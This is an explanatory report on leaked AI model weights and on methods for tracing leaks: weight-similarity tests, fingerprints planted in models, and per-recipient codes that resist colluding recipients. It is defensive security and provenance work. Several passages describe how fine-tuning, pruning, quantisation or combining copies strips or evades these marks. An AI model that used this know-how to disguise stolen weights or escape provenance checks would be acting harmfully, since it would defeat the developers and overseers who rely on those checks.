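Stable Diffusion may have leaked before its public release. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* records that the model reportedly appeared on 4chan early and that users made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with it. The entry is dated 17 August 2022, five days before the release, and rests on a single report. How the model leaked does not seem to be public.

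When Stability AI announced SDXL 0.9, a preview of a later image model, it offered the weights for research and promised an open release in mid-July 2023, together with version 1.0. The *SDXL 0.9 Research License Agreement* allowed a person to sign for an employer as well as for themselves. One signature could therefore cover a whole laboratory, and Stability AI would have had fewer signatures than there were people with access to the files.

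People other than researchers also received the preview. Civitai, a website where hobbyists share image models, kept a dated log of news about it that mentions "a number of testers and community creators" with early access (Civitai, 2023). In *This repository is publicly accessible*, a Hugging Face thread started by JohnCe, the makers of another image model said that they had built it on SDXL 0.9 and that Stability AI had given them access. The total number of recipients is not public.

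Civitai had noted the leak to torrent sites by 9 July. That day it also recorded that anyone could now download the model from Hugging Face, a change made "quietly" and without any official announcement that it had seen. Two days later Stability AI required applications again, but accepted all of them. It may have seen little point in turning people away any longer, or someone may have changed a setting by mistake. The open access would have made the leak harder to trace, because a copy posted after 9 July could have come from anyone. Stability AI is not known to have confirmed the leak or said who was responsible. SDXL 1.0 came out on 26 July, at least 17 days after the preview leaked.

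Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, leaked only about a day before its release. Meta's licence on Hugging Face gives the release date as 23 July 2024. GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked*, a newsletter published that day, said the model had "allegedly" leaked on Hugging Face and 4chan the day before. Wallstreetcn's *Meta's Llama-3.1-405B leaked, available for download, outperforming GPT-4o!* (2024) described a torrent of about 764 gigabytes and an earlier copy on Hugging Face that had since disappeared.

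The size is about right. At 16 bits each, 405 billion weights take up 810 gigabytes, or 754 in the binary gigabytes (1,024³ bytes) that many file-sharing programs use. This is some evidence that the files were genuine, though anyone can make a fake file of the right size.

The accounts of how the model got out are mostly guesses. NewBeeNLP, in *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta’s Newest LLM*, suggested that the owner of the Hugging Face repository had failed to make it private in time. If so, someone preparing for the launch made a mistake, and anyone who saw the page before it vanished could have made the torrent. Some users quoted by Wallstreetcn traced the leak to a GitHub page belonging to Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business. They may have been confusing two leaks, because the model's test scores had leaked at about the same time. Others suspected that Meta had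 leaked the model deliberately. That is possible, but Meta had little to gain from leaking it on Monday when it was going to release it on Tuesday.

Few people probably gained much from the early copy either. Wallstreetcn reported a download speed of about 14 megabytes a second, at which the torrent would have taken about 15 hours. Meta is not known to have commented on the leak, and finding the source is unlikely to have been urgent.

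### Incidents in 2026

The most recent of these leaks happened in July 2024. Others may well have happened in 2025 and 2026, particularly leaks of small models, which few newspapers would cover.

In September 2026, *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) reported that Mistral had denied a new break-in after someone offered code for sale that looked much like code leaked in May. It isn't clear whether any weights were taken. In another incident that year, intruders broke into Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, says that they accessed incomplete weights belonging to some customers, but it does not mention anyone posting them.

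### The table of times

The table covers the six leaks in which somebody posted the weights. Each interval starts at the first known posting, and "not public" means there is no known public statement.

| Model | First posted | Who had the weights beforehand | Time to developer's confirmation | Time to public statement of the kind of source | Time to a named person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | By 17 August 2022 | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
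| NovelAI's image model | About 6 October 2022 | The company, then an intruder | 55 days at most | About a week, in the press | Not public |
| LLaMA | 2 March 2023 | Meta and approved applicants, number not public | Not public; partial statement after 4 days | Not public | Not public |
| SDXL 0.9 | By 9 July 2023 | Stability AI, researchers, testers and model makers, number not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
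| Mistral's early model | About 28 January 2024 | Mistral and "a few selected customers" | About 3 days | About 3 days | Not public |
| Llama 3.1 405B | About 22 July 2024 | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |

The 55 days listed for NovelAI end with the GitHub notice of 30 November. The figure would be 37 if the requests to Google are genuine. The real interval was probably much shorter, because the company was publicly arguing about stolen code within about a week of the break-in. The partial statement listed for LLaMA is Meta's remark about people trying to get around its approval process.

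The date of a public statement gives only an upper limit on how long the tracing took, since the developer may have known the source earlier. Mistral traced its leak to a customer's employee in about three days at most, assuming its conclusion was correct. For the four models whose kind of source is listed as "not public", there is no upper or lower limit.

### How much six cases can show

Nobody has publicly named a leaker in any of the six cases, but six cases are only weak evidence that leakers are rarely named. If developers named the leaker 40% of the time, six cases in a row without a name would still occur about 5% of the time (0.6^6 ≈ 0.047). The six are also far from a random sample of leaks.

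The table includes only models that somebody posted. People who post a model publicly probably differ from people who steal one to use or sell. They may be more careless, like whoever left a download link in the LLaMA torrent. They also give investigators a file to examine and usually an account to ask about, which a thief who keeps quiet does not. The table may therefore make leaks look easier to trace than they generally are.

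For half of the leaks in the table, however, the developer had little reason to look for the source, and even less to announce it. Stable Diffusion, SDXL 0.9 and Llama 3.1 405B were all about to become freely available, so the leaks did their developers little harm beyond spoiling the launches. An investigation would have taken up engineers' time in a busy week, and would most likely have identified a partner, an employee or an enthusiastic tester.

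The table doesn't establish why Mistral said so quickly where its leak came from, because Mistral is the only developer in it that did so, and anything that sets Mistral apart from the others would fit. The obvious explanation is that few customers had the model, but Mistral also had a chief executive who was willing to joke about the leak, and the leaked model was an old one. Any of these might be the reason. Llama 3.1 405B may also have had few recipients, if only Meta and a few launch partners held copies, yet no statement followed its leak.

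The idea that marked copies lead to quick public answers has even less support. Of these developers, only Mistral is known to have claimed that its leaked copy had a watermark, and the watermark may have played no part in the tracing. The download link in the LLaMA torrent was probably nearly as useful as a recipient mark. It may have helped the developer privately, but no public answer followed.

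Tracing might also go faster if the company is already investigating an intrusion, because it is collecting logs before anyone asks about the weights. In NovelAI's case, the press was reporting the route within about a week, the second-fastest time in the table. But knowing that the file got out through a break-in reveals little about who took it, and the suspects then include anyone who could have reached the company's systems, rather than only known recipients.

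The Fireworks AI incident does not belong in the table, but it suggests that even the first part can be slow. According to 林, the company discovered on 6 October 2026 that someone was using its internal credentials without permission, and it began notifying customers the next day. Its first statement said that it had detected no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. Intruders got into its development machines on 24 October, the day after a security incident at one of its cloud suppliers. On 10 November, 35 days after discovering the first intrusion and 17 days after the second, Fireworks AI disclosed that the intruders had reached model weights. By then it had called in the police and hired Unit 42, the investigations arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, but it had not publicly named a culprit.

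## Establishing which model has leaked

A developer can check whether a file contains its model by comparing it with the original. Outsiders usually don't have the original, so the people who tested miqu in January 2024 had to judge it mostly by its answers. Identifying a model is harder for everyone when nobody has posted a file and the suspected model is running on someone else's server.

### With the file in hand

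The quickest check is to compare the leaked file's hash with that of the suspected original. If somebody has quantised the model, the hashes won't match, and investigators have to examine the file's contents.

Next they can compare the structure: the number of layers, the dimensions of each matrix (a grid of weights) and the tokenizer. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a free tool that checks the structure before comparing any weights. A match is weak evidence, because developers copy successful designs. OpenLLaMA, for example, has the same dimensions as Meta's LLaMA, but its developers trained it independently. The tool's reference collection includes OpenLLaMA to test whether the tool can tell the two apart. A mismatch isn't conclusive either, since people sometimes add layers to a model or change its tokenizer.

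The main evidence comes from the weights. A common measure is cosine similarity, which treats the weights in a layer as one long list and compares it with the list from the matching layer of the other model. For lists a and b, each with n weights:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (√(a₁² + … + aₙ²) × √(b₁² + … + bₙ²))

The result is 1 if the lists are identical or differ only in scale, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

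Suppose a layer has four weights, 0.31, −0.12, 0.48 and −0.27, and somebody quantises them to the nearest tenth, giving 0.3, −0.1, 0.5 and −0.3. The numerator of the cosine similarity is 0.093 + 0.012 + 0.240 + 0.081 = 0.426. The denominator is √0.4138 × √0.44, or about 0.427, so the similarity is 0.998. An unrelated layer with the weights 0.22, 0.41, −0.05 and 0.18 has a similarity of −0.17 to the original.

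Rounding changed all four weights, so the new file would have a completely different hash. But it moved each weight only slightly, some up and some down, and the overall pattern remained.

With four weights, two unrelated layers could easily look alike by chance. For unrelated lists of n random weights, the similarity is typically around 1/√n away from zero. Real layers have millions of weights, and Bin Adil and Aamir compare samples of about half a million for each type of matrix, for which 1/√n is about 0.0014. They tested a 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B in GGUF, the format of the miqu files. Its similarity was 0.998 to the original and 0.003 to an unrelated model with the same dimensions. The tool needed to read only 149 megabytes of the 4.4-gigabyte file.

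Bin Adil and Aamir also tested the tool, which combines cosine similarity with three other measures, on models whose publishers had documented what they were based on. It picked the right parent for all 13 models in the scored test and reported no matches in 107 comparisons between models from different families. A true error rate of nearly 3% could still produce no errors in 107 comparisons, and they describe the result as "no errors at this scale". The tool found no match for SOLAR, a model whose makers had expanded an existing one from 32 layers to 48. Bin Adil and Aamir also warn that someone who sets out to disguise a model can defeat most of their measures.

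Even a correct match can leave open which version of a model has leaked. Nous-Hermes, a further-trained version of Llama 2, scored 0.9998 against Llama 2, so it was closer to Llama 2 than the 4-bit Mistral file, a quantised copy with no further training, was to its original. The tool therefore can't reliably tell a heavily quantised copy from a lightly retrained one. This matters when a secret model was trained from a public one. Mistral had retrained its leaked model from Llama 2, so an outsider who compared the weights with every public model might well have traced them to Llama 2 and learned nothing about Mistral.

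A person accused of using a leaked model might reply that they had only distilled it. Comparing weights is a good way to check this, because a distilled model has weights of its own. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, remove a pattern that training produces in all models of this kind, then compare what remains. In their tests on GPT-2 and some smaller networks, every descendant that had been retrained, pruned (had its less important weights set to zero) or quantised scored higher than every independent or distilled model. They also correctly identified which three of ten public models were related to Llama 2. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so the perfect separation in those tests may not carry over to the largest models. Their measure can't show which of two related models came first, but a developer's dated records usually can.

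The accused might instead claim to have followed the same recipe and ended up with a similar model. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test this claim. Developers fill a model with random numbers before training. The researchers found that these numbers already make the model favour certain outputs, and that a faint trace of this preference survives training. They trained small models from four different random starts on the same data in the same order. Each trained model matched its own start, with p-values of 0.0006 or less in their main test. (A p-value is the probability of a match at least this strong if the models are unrelated.) When they paired trained models with the wrong starts, the p-values ranged from 0.035 to 0.43, all above the 0.01 threshold they set for a match.

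### With only a service that answers questions

Someone who steals a model may build a product on it instead of posting it, and then the developer can only send the product questions and study the answers. Identifying the model this way is much easier if the developer planted the same ownership mark in every copy before the leak.

In the simplest kind of fingerprint, the developer trains the model to give an odd, secret answer to a secret question. A service that gives the same answer is almost certainly running that model. One such method, Instructional Fingerprinting, uses eight questions made of random characters, all with the same answer. Another, Scalable Fingerprinting, uses up to 1,024 ordinary-looking questions with slightly wrong answers, such as "Deutsch" for the official language of Germany.

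These marks often disappear when people change the model for innocent reasons. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) tested both methods and one of their own on three models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights. The table counts the cases in which they found the mark on all five attempts.

| Change | Instructional Fingerprinting | Scalable Fingerprinting | Gloaguen and colleagues' mark |
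|---|---|---|---|
| Quantising to 8 bits | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Quantising to 4 bits | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Pruning half the weights | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Further training on general or mathematical questions | 1 of 18 | 1 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Adding an instruction that names the company running the model | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

They had an interest in making the older methods look bad, but another group's tests of Instructional Fingerprinting gave partly the same result. In *EverTracer*, Xu, Han and Xing (2025) found that further training completely removed the fingerprint from Llama 2 and Llama 3, although most or all of it survived in a Mistral model.

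Gloaguen and colleagues spread their mark over a whole subject area, which in their main experiments is anything written in French. A secret key divides the model's vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and they train the model to choose green ones slightly more often when it answers French questions. A reader doesn't notice. The developer, who has the key, sends the suspected service 1,000 French questions and counts the green tokens in the answers. Apart from a small correction, the test is:

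z = (g − γ) / √(γ(1 − γ)/n)

Here n is the number of tokens, g is the share that are green, and γ is the share expected from an unmarked model. Suppose γ is 50% and a marked model reaches 51%. In one answer of 200 tokens, z is 0.28, which could easily be chance. In 100,000 tokens, z is 6.3, and an unmarked model would score that high by chance less than once in a billion tries. The developer can therefore still detect a mark that changes have weakened by asking more questions. A thousand questions cost about 20 cents at the prices the paper uses.

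Gloaguen and colleagues found this mark in every run of every test, including after further training on French conversations and after another model had paraphrased the answers. They never found it in the three unmarked models. Adding the mark changed average scores on eight benchmarks by at most about one percentage point. The method depends on keeping the subject secret, since the operator of a service could otherwise refuse to answer questions about it.

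A later retest gives some reason for caution about false positives. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) reports p-values for three marked models, each tested in 16 settings on 1,000 general questions outside the marked subject, where the test should find nothing. Seven of the 48 p-values were below 0.01, compared with about 0.5 expected by chance. The mark may have spread slightly beyond its subject, which would be harmless in a model that really carries it. But all seven came from the two Qwen models, whose unmarked versions also had fairly low p-values, 0.039 and 0.014, so Qwen models may slightly favour the green tokens even without the mark. A developer would be wise to test many unmarked models with the same key before accusing anyone.

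EverTracer, the method of Xu and colleagues, uses ordinary texts instead of secret answers. The developer trains the model on 100 of these texts, such as news articles, until it has memorised them. To check a suspect model, the developer compares the probability it gives to each text with the probability it gives to versions in which about a third of the words are different. A model that has memorised a text gives the exact wording an unusually high probability. Some texts would get a high probability from any model, so the developer allows for this by repeating the comparison with a reference model trained on similar articles.

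Xu and colleagues tried this on four models with 7 or 8 billion weights and recognised 97% to 100% of the memorised texts, with a threshold that wrongly flagged at most 5% of unseen ones. That 5% is the error rate for individual texts, not the chance of wrongly accusing a company. After further training, the results depended heavily on the texts. With one set of news articles, the recognition rate stayed at 82% or more in 11 of 12 cases and fell to 15% in the twelfth. With a different set, it was below 40% in five of the 12 cases. Pruning Llama 2 reduced the rate to between 13% and 72%.

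Even a rate of 15% can be strong evidence when many texts are tested. If an unmarked model had a 5% chance of triggering the test on each text independently, the chance of it triggering the test on 15 or more of 100 texts would be about 1 in 7,000. The greater practical obstacle is that the developer needs the probability of each token, which the operator of a service running a stolen model has no obligation to provide.

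A developer that planted no mark in its model can still compare the suspect's answers with those of its own model. Similar answers are not enough to identify a leak, because most good models agree about most things. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes an earlier method, Model Provenance Testing, that also measures how similar unrelated models' answers are to those of the developer's model. The suspect's answers have to be more similar than the unrelated models' answers are.

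Zeng, Chen and Wu (2026), in *Beyond QA Matching*, reword multiple-choice questions and measure how a model's probabilities for A, B, C and D shift. Their method ranked the true parent first for all 22 models with a documented parent. They had more trouble finding one cut-off score that would separate parents from other members of the same family. A randomly chosen pair of a model and its parent outscored a randomly chosen pair of other relatives about 90% of the time. So if the true parent is missing from the candidates, as an unreleased model would be for anyone outside the company, one of its relatives might be mistaken for it.

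Tests that need only the text of the answers make more mistakes. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares how often models give each possible one-token answer. At the setting where its two error rates are equal, it misses 7.3% of true matches and wrongly accepts 7.3% of false ones. The experiment had 165 true pairs and 27,060 false ones, so the test would accept about 153 true matches and nearly 2,000 false ones, and more than nine in ten of its matches would be wrong. *Stemma* (2026), which presents another such test, also reports results with false positives held to 1%, because a wrong claim can have legal consequences and damage reputations. At that rate, 27,060 false pairs would still produce about 270 false matches. The results are much better when the developer already suspects one particular service.

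If a model has been heavily retrained, investigators who rely on its answers alone may also identify the wrong family. In the same experiment, one of Nvidia's Nemotron models, built from Llama 3.3, gave answers closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama model.

### The Pangu dispute

In 2025 an anonymous group publicly accused Huawei of building a model on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Alibaba had already published that model's weights, so this was not a leak, but as in a leak, the technical question was whether one set of weights came from another.

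Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion weights, on 30 June. On 4 July a group calling itself HonestAGI posted an analysis on GitHub. The paper version, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), claims that Huawei made Pangu by "upcycling" Qwen, which means turning it from an ordinary model into a mixture of experts and training it further.

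Yoon and colleagues based the claim on how widely the models' weights are spread, not on cosine similarity. They measured this spread by calculating the standard deviation of each of four matrices in the attention part of every layer (the part that relates words to one another). This gave them four curves per model, showing how the spread changes from the first layer to the last. The correlations between Pangu's curves and Qwen's were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs of models they compared had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7.

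They also checked some models with known parents. An Nvidia model's curves were almost identical to those of the Llama model it came from. The most relevant comparison is Qwen1.5-MoE, which Alibaba had upcycled from a smaller model and which still resembled its parent.

Huawei denied the claim on 5 July. According to *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model After Allegations of Copying Alibaba's* (zhangxinyue, 2025), the company said it had developed Pangu from scratch on its own Ascend chips and had not continued training anyone else's model. HonestAGI had also pointed to a line in Pangu's code reading "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". Huawei replied that it used open-source code in the normal way and marked it as the licences required. This is a reasonable answer, since reusing someone's code doesn't require using their weights, but it doesn't show where Pangu's weights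 came from.

Some commentators objected, with some justification, that standard deviations are not enough to show that two models are related. The method reduces a matrix with millions of weights to one number, and curves made of such numbers can look alike even when the models are unrelated. If the standard deviations in one model's first four layers are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and in another's they are 1, 3, 4 and 6, the correlation is 0.99, even if the models share no weights. The unrelated pairs had correlations of 0.3 to 0.7, a high baseline compared with the cosine similarity of 0.003 for the unrelated model in the Mistral test. Some pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9, not far below Pangu's score.

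Still, the objection does not explain why Pangu's score was unusually high on all four matrices. Bin Adil and Aamir took the method seriously enough to make it one of the four measures in their own tool. The result is probably best treated as a good reason to look more closely. Yoon and colleagues went much further. They suggested that Huawei had fabricated parts of its technical report and that the model's main contributors probably knew, but standard deviations cannot show what Huawei's engineers knew.

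The structural evidence was mixed too. Pangu and Qwen use different tokenizers, which seems to count against the claim. Yoon and colleagues guessed that Huawei had replaced the weights for tokens that didn't match, but offered no proof.

The analysis soon disappeared from GitHub, but The Decoder found an archived copy (*Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*). Alibaba had not commented by 7 July. Bin Adil and Aamir write that no neutral party was able to repeat the calculation, which is a little puzzling because it is simple and both companies had published their weights. But repeating it would only have confirmed the correlation, and the dispute was about what the correlation meant. Training records from the first day would have been much better evidence, but Huawei is not known to have released any.

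## Marking each copy so that it points to its recipient

If a developer gave every recipient the same file, no lineage test can distinguish their copies. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that recognises a model without any planted mark. Xu and colleagues designed an ownership mark, but it is identical in every copy. In the invented case of Heron, either method would leave all forty laboratories under suspicion. To narrow the list, the company has to make each copy slightly different before sending it out.

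### Marked previews of films

Film studios have the same problem with screeners, the preview copies they send to critics before a film comes out. In a newsletter about the LLaMA leak, the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, noted that studios put watermarks and tracking technology on screeners. It suggested that AI developers could encrypt their weights or hide a "Trojan" in each copy, a secret response that identifies it.

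Suppose a studio films two versions of each of ten scenes, one with a background lamp on and one with it off, and gives each critic a different combination. Ten scenes allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, enough for 1,000 critics. When a copy turns up online, the studio checks the lamp in the first scene, which rules out about half the critics, then in the second, which rules out about half of the rest, and so on. *Discrete Distributions in the Tardos Scheme, Revisited* (Laarhoven and de Weger, 2013) compares this to a binary search. Each two-way difference is one bit, and telling n recipients apart takes at least log₂(n) bits, rounded up. Telling Heron's forty laboratories apart would take six.

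A model has billions of weights, so it has far more room for hidden differences than a film. Marks in both have to survive compression, since pirates shrink films much as people quantise models. Marks in a model may also have to survive further training, which has no real equivalent in film.

### Writing a code into the weights

The developer assigns each recipient a code, which is a string of bits, and embeds it in the weights of that recipient's copy of the model. It records which code went to whom, along with the secret key needed to read the codes. If a copy leaks, the developer uses the key to extract a string of bits from the weights and looks for the recorded code that differs from that string in the fewest places.

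A developer can hide a bit in a model's weights by using a key that assigns +1 or −1 to each weight. The developer multiplies every weight by its number in the key and adds up the results. A positive total stands for 1 and a negative total for 0. If the weights are 0.31, −0.12, 0.48 and −0.27 and the key is −1, −1, +1, +1, the total is −0.31 + 0.12 + 0.48 − 0.27 = 0.02, which stands for 1. To change the bit to 0, the developer moves each weight by 0.02 in whichever direction lowers the total. The weights become 0.33, −0.10, 0.46 and −0.29, which gives a total of −0.06.

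This mark is too fragile to be useful. Rounding the new weights to the nearest tenth gives 0.3, −0.1, 0.5 and −0.3, so the total becomes 0 and the bit is lost.

Using more weights solves the problem. With a million weights of typical size 0.3, the unmarked total is usually around 300 above or below zero (0.3 × √1,000,000), because the positive and negative terms mostly cancel. Moving each weight by only 0.0009 changes the total by 900, enough to turn +300 into −600. Rounding to the nearest tenth moves individual weights by up to 0.05, far more than the mark does, but the errors go in both directions and typically add up to only about 29, so the bit easily survives. A 128-bit code needs 128 keys and 128 overlapping sets of changes, which together typically move each weight by about 0.01.

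Rather than shift the weights blindly, a developer can train the model to carry the code while it keeps doing its job. Shao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *FedTracker*, did this for federated learning, in which several organisations train one model together without pooling their data. Each participant holds a complete copy, so any of them could leak it. The training minimises a penalty for each copy:

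penalty = max(δ − b₁f₁, 0) + max(δ − b₂f₂, 0) + … + max(δ − bₘfₘ, 0)

Here m is the number of bits, each f is an intended bit written as +1 or −1, each b is the total the key gives for that bit, and δ is a safety margin. The penalty is zero once every total has the right sign and a magnitude of at least δ.

To trace a copy, Shao and colleagues score each participant by using that participant's key and code to add up the products b × f, with each product capped at δ. They suspect the participant with the highest score. Using the totals instead of just their signs makes ties less likely, and the cap prevents one very strong bit from outweighing several wrong ones.

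Up to 50 participants each received a 128-bit code, and the codes identified the right participant in every test. Accuracy fell by no more than 1%. Quantising the weights to 8 bits or training for 30 more passes hardly affected the codes.

The models were small image classifiers, however, and quantising to 8 bits is much milder than the 4-bit and 2-bit quantisation used for some miqu files. Shao and colleagues also put the codes in batch normalisation layers, which most large language models don't have. Their results are a good reason to try recipient marks on language models, but only weak evidence that this method would work on them.

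### How often the wrong recipient is accused

Codes of the minimum length don't tolerate misread bits. With 1,000 recipients and 10-bit codes, 1,000 of the 1,024 possible codes are in use, so one misread bit nearly always produces another recipient's code. With longer codes, most possible strings are unassigned.

Suppose the developer picks n codes of m bits at random, and accuses a recipient only if their code differs from the extracted string in at most t places. The number of strings that differ from the extracted one in exactly i places is C(m,i), the number of ways to choose i places out of m. An innocent recipient's code is equally likely to be any of the 2ᵐ possible strings. The chance that it falls within t places of the extracted string is therefore the number of strings that close, divided by 2ᵐ. With at most n innocent recipients, this gives an upper limit:

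false accusation rate ≤ n × 2⁻ᵐ × [C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,t)]

For 1,000 recipients, 128 bits and up to 20 errors, the sum in brackets is about 1.46 × 10²³ and 2¹²⁸ is about 3.40 × 10³⁸. The limit is therefore about 4.3 × 10⁻¹³, or one in 2.3 trillion. It is so low because an innocent recipient's code normally differs from the extracted string in about 64 places, so it is extremely unlikely to differ in 20 or fewer by chance.

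The calculation holds whatever damaged the leaked file, provided nobody used an innocent recipient's code to make it. If a thief steals a laboratory's copy and posts it, the mark will point to that laboratory.

The calculation also assumes that the records are right. If the company sends the wrong file to one recipient in 10,000, a mix-up is more than 200 million times as likely as a chance match. The figure of one in 2.3 trillion covers only coincidence, and almost any other source of error will be more likely.

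An accused recipient might also point out that the developer had every marked copy first. Shao and colleagues assume that the operator of the server that makes the copies is honest. If a dishonest employee at the developer posted a customer's copy, the mark would implicate the customer. The developer can reduce this risk by deleting each copy after delivery and letting very few people see the codes, but the mark can't rule out a leak by an employee.

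The limit of t errors is important because some recipient's code will always be the nearest match. If thieves took the developer's unmarked original, and the developer accused whoever had the nearest code, that recipient would be innocent. With the limit, the developer can conclude that none of the codes fits.

If the limit on errors is too low, the developer will miss some leakers. Suppose quantising and retraining flip each bit independently. With a limit of 20 errors, the developer will miss the leaker about 1.6% of the time if each bit has a 10% chance of flipping, and about 87% of the time if the chance is 20%. Raising the limit to 30 reduces that 87% to about 14%, while the upper bound on the chance of a false accusation rises to 6.5 × 10⁻⁷, still less than one in a million. A developer that expects people to modify the model heavily would probably do better with a limit of 30.

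### Recipients who combine their copies

Recipients of a model can compare their copies, find where they differ, and combine them into a version that matches none of the originals. Researchers call this collusion. Suppose one recipient's copy carries the code 1100 and another's carries 1010. The first and last bits are the same in both copies, so the pair can't tell that anything is hidden there, but they can choose either value for the middle two. They might produce 1110 or 1000, and either could be an innocent recipient's code.

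Dan Boneh and James Shaw designed codes against collusion in the 1990s. In 2003, Gábor Tardos introduced codes whose length is roughly the square root of theirs in *Optimal probabilistic fingerprint codes*. Both rely on the assumption that colluders can alter only the bits where their copies differ.

For each position in a Tardos code, the developer picks a secret probability p, usually close to 0 or 1, and gives each recipient a 1 with that probability and a 0 otherwise. Sharing a rare bit with the leaked copy is more suspicious than sharing a common one. Laarhoven and de Weger's *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (2011) analyses a version in which recipients gain points if their bit matches the leaked copy's and lose the same number if it doesn't. That number is √((1 − p)/p) for a recipient with a 1 and √(p/(1 − p)) for a recipient with a 0.

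If p is 0.1, these come to 3 points and a third of a point. When the leaked copy has a 1, an innocent recipient has a 10% chance of gaining 3 points and a 90% chance of losing a third of a point, which averages to zero. The average is also zero when the leaked copy has a 0. Colluders can't all keep their scores near zero, because every bit in the leaked copy comes from at least one of them.

Suppose there are c colluders among n recipients, and the developer wants the probability of accusing anyone innocent to be at most ε. Tardos's original code needs this many bits:

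length = 100 × c² × ln(n/ε)

For three colluders among 1,000 recipients and an ε of 0.001, the length is 100 × 9 × 13.8155, or about 12,434 bits. Laarhoven and de Weger reduced the factor of 100 to 23.79, which shortens the length to about 2,958 bits. At that length, they would accuse anyone who scores more than about 334 points. An innocent recipient's score has a standard deviation of about 54, so the true risk of a false accusation is probably well below 0.001.

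Codes that only need to resist very small groups of colluders can be much shorter. *Short collusion-secure fingerprint codes against three pirates* (Nuida, 2010) combines scores with a search for every group of three recipients who could have produced the leaked code together. A guilty recipient should appear in many more of these groups than an innocent one. By the paper's formula, about 200 bits are enough for 1,000 recipients and an error rate of 0.001. The search takes a lot of computation because 1,000 recipients form about 166 million groups of three.

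Even a 200-bit code is 20 times as long as the ten-bit minimum, and a 2,958-bit code is nearly 300 times as long. In the example with a million weights, the 2,958-bit code would typically move each weight by about 0.05 instead of 0.01, which might noticeably harm the model. Spreading the code over 23 million weights would reduce the change to 0.01. A large language model has more than enough weights for this, so code length is probably not the main obstacle to hiding a code in them.

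Before language models became large, Chen, Darvish Rohani and Koushanfar put an anti-collusion code into neural networks (*DeepMarks*, 2018). They trained each copy to minimise L₀ + γ × MSE(f − Xw), where L₀ measures the model's ordinary errors, f is the recipient's pattern, X is the secret key, and w contains the averaged weights of the marked layer. MSE is the mean squared difference between the recipient's pattern and the pattern read from the weights using the key, and γ sets how much that difference counts relative to L₀.

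Each recipient's copy carries a code designed so that the 1s a small group has in common identify the group. In the smallest example, seven recipients have seven-bit codes. Recipient 6 has 1100110 and recipient 7 has 1110001. If these two merge their copies, a clear 1 remains only where both codes have a 1. This gives 1100000, which no other pair among the seven would leave.

In the main experiment, each of 31 users had a 31-bit code. Chen and colleagues identified every colluder and accused no innocent users when five or fewer users colluded. As the groups grew, they began to accuse innocent users, and the share of colluders they caught eventually fell to 19%.

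Marking did not reduce accuracy. A model that recognised handwritten digits scored 99.72% with a mark and 99.66% after the same amount of training without one. The codes also survived further training and heavy pruning. However, Chen and colleagues used small image models and did not test quantisation.

Nuida argues that a large conspiracy is hard to arrange in secret when the distributor knows its users, as with confidential documents inside a company. Gated release is similar, but preparing for three colluders may still not be enough, because one person can obtain three copies by applying under three names, and an intruder may break into several laboratories. Laarhoven and de Weger count each copy as a separate user, even if one person has several. The codes also guarantee only that the developer will probably catch one member of the group, who may or may not identify the others.

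### Marks for language models

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, mark copies with secret questions and answers. Gloaguen and colleagues tested the same method as an ownership mark. To identify recipients, the developer trains a different selection of questions into each copy. The developer can then trace a copy running on someone else's server by asking it the questions, whereas reading the codes in DeepMarks or FedTracker requires the model file.

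Each answer has to be unusual enough to identify the copy but sensible enough that learning it doesn't damage the model. Nasery and colleagues rank possible next tokens by their probability under the unmarked model. They skip the most likely tokens, which together account for about 80% of the probability, and pick one of the next three at random. The unmarked model gives the chosen answers an average probability of 1.4%.

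Nasery and colleagues trained up to 24,576 secret questions into Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, and report no significant loss on a standard set of benchmarks. This figure does not show how many recipients the method can serve, because copies share questions. If every copy had its own questions, colluders could recognise a secret question because only one of their copies would give the odd answer. They therefore draw the questions for all copies from a common pool and give each question to each copy with a fixed probability.

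The collusion experiment used 2,048 copies and gave each copy any particular question with a probability of 24.3%. With a pool of 2,048 questions, each copy has about 498. Suppose one copy leaks unchanged. Its recipient scores about 498, one point for each expected answer. Any other recipient's copy has only about a quarter of the same questions, so that recipient scores around 121, give or take 10. If further training makes the leaked model forget 40% of the answers, the scores fall to about 299 and 73, which are still far apart.

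Nasery and colleagues report nearly perfect detection against three colluders once the pool has more than 2,048 questions. Detection here means identifying one of the colluders, not all three. The experiment was probably a simulation, since training 2,048 copies of a language model would be expensive.

The pool size that guarantees detection grows steeply with the number of colluders, K, in proportion to 2ᴷ × Kᴷ⁺¹. Going from three to five colluders multiplies it by more than 770. Nasery and colleagues expect groups to stay small because K colluders have to run K models to answer each request. That expectation is reasonable for people selling access to a model, but less so for people who combine their copies once and post the result.

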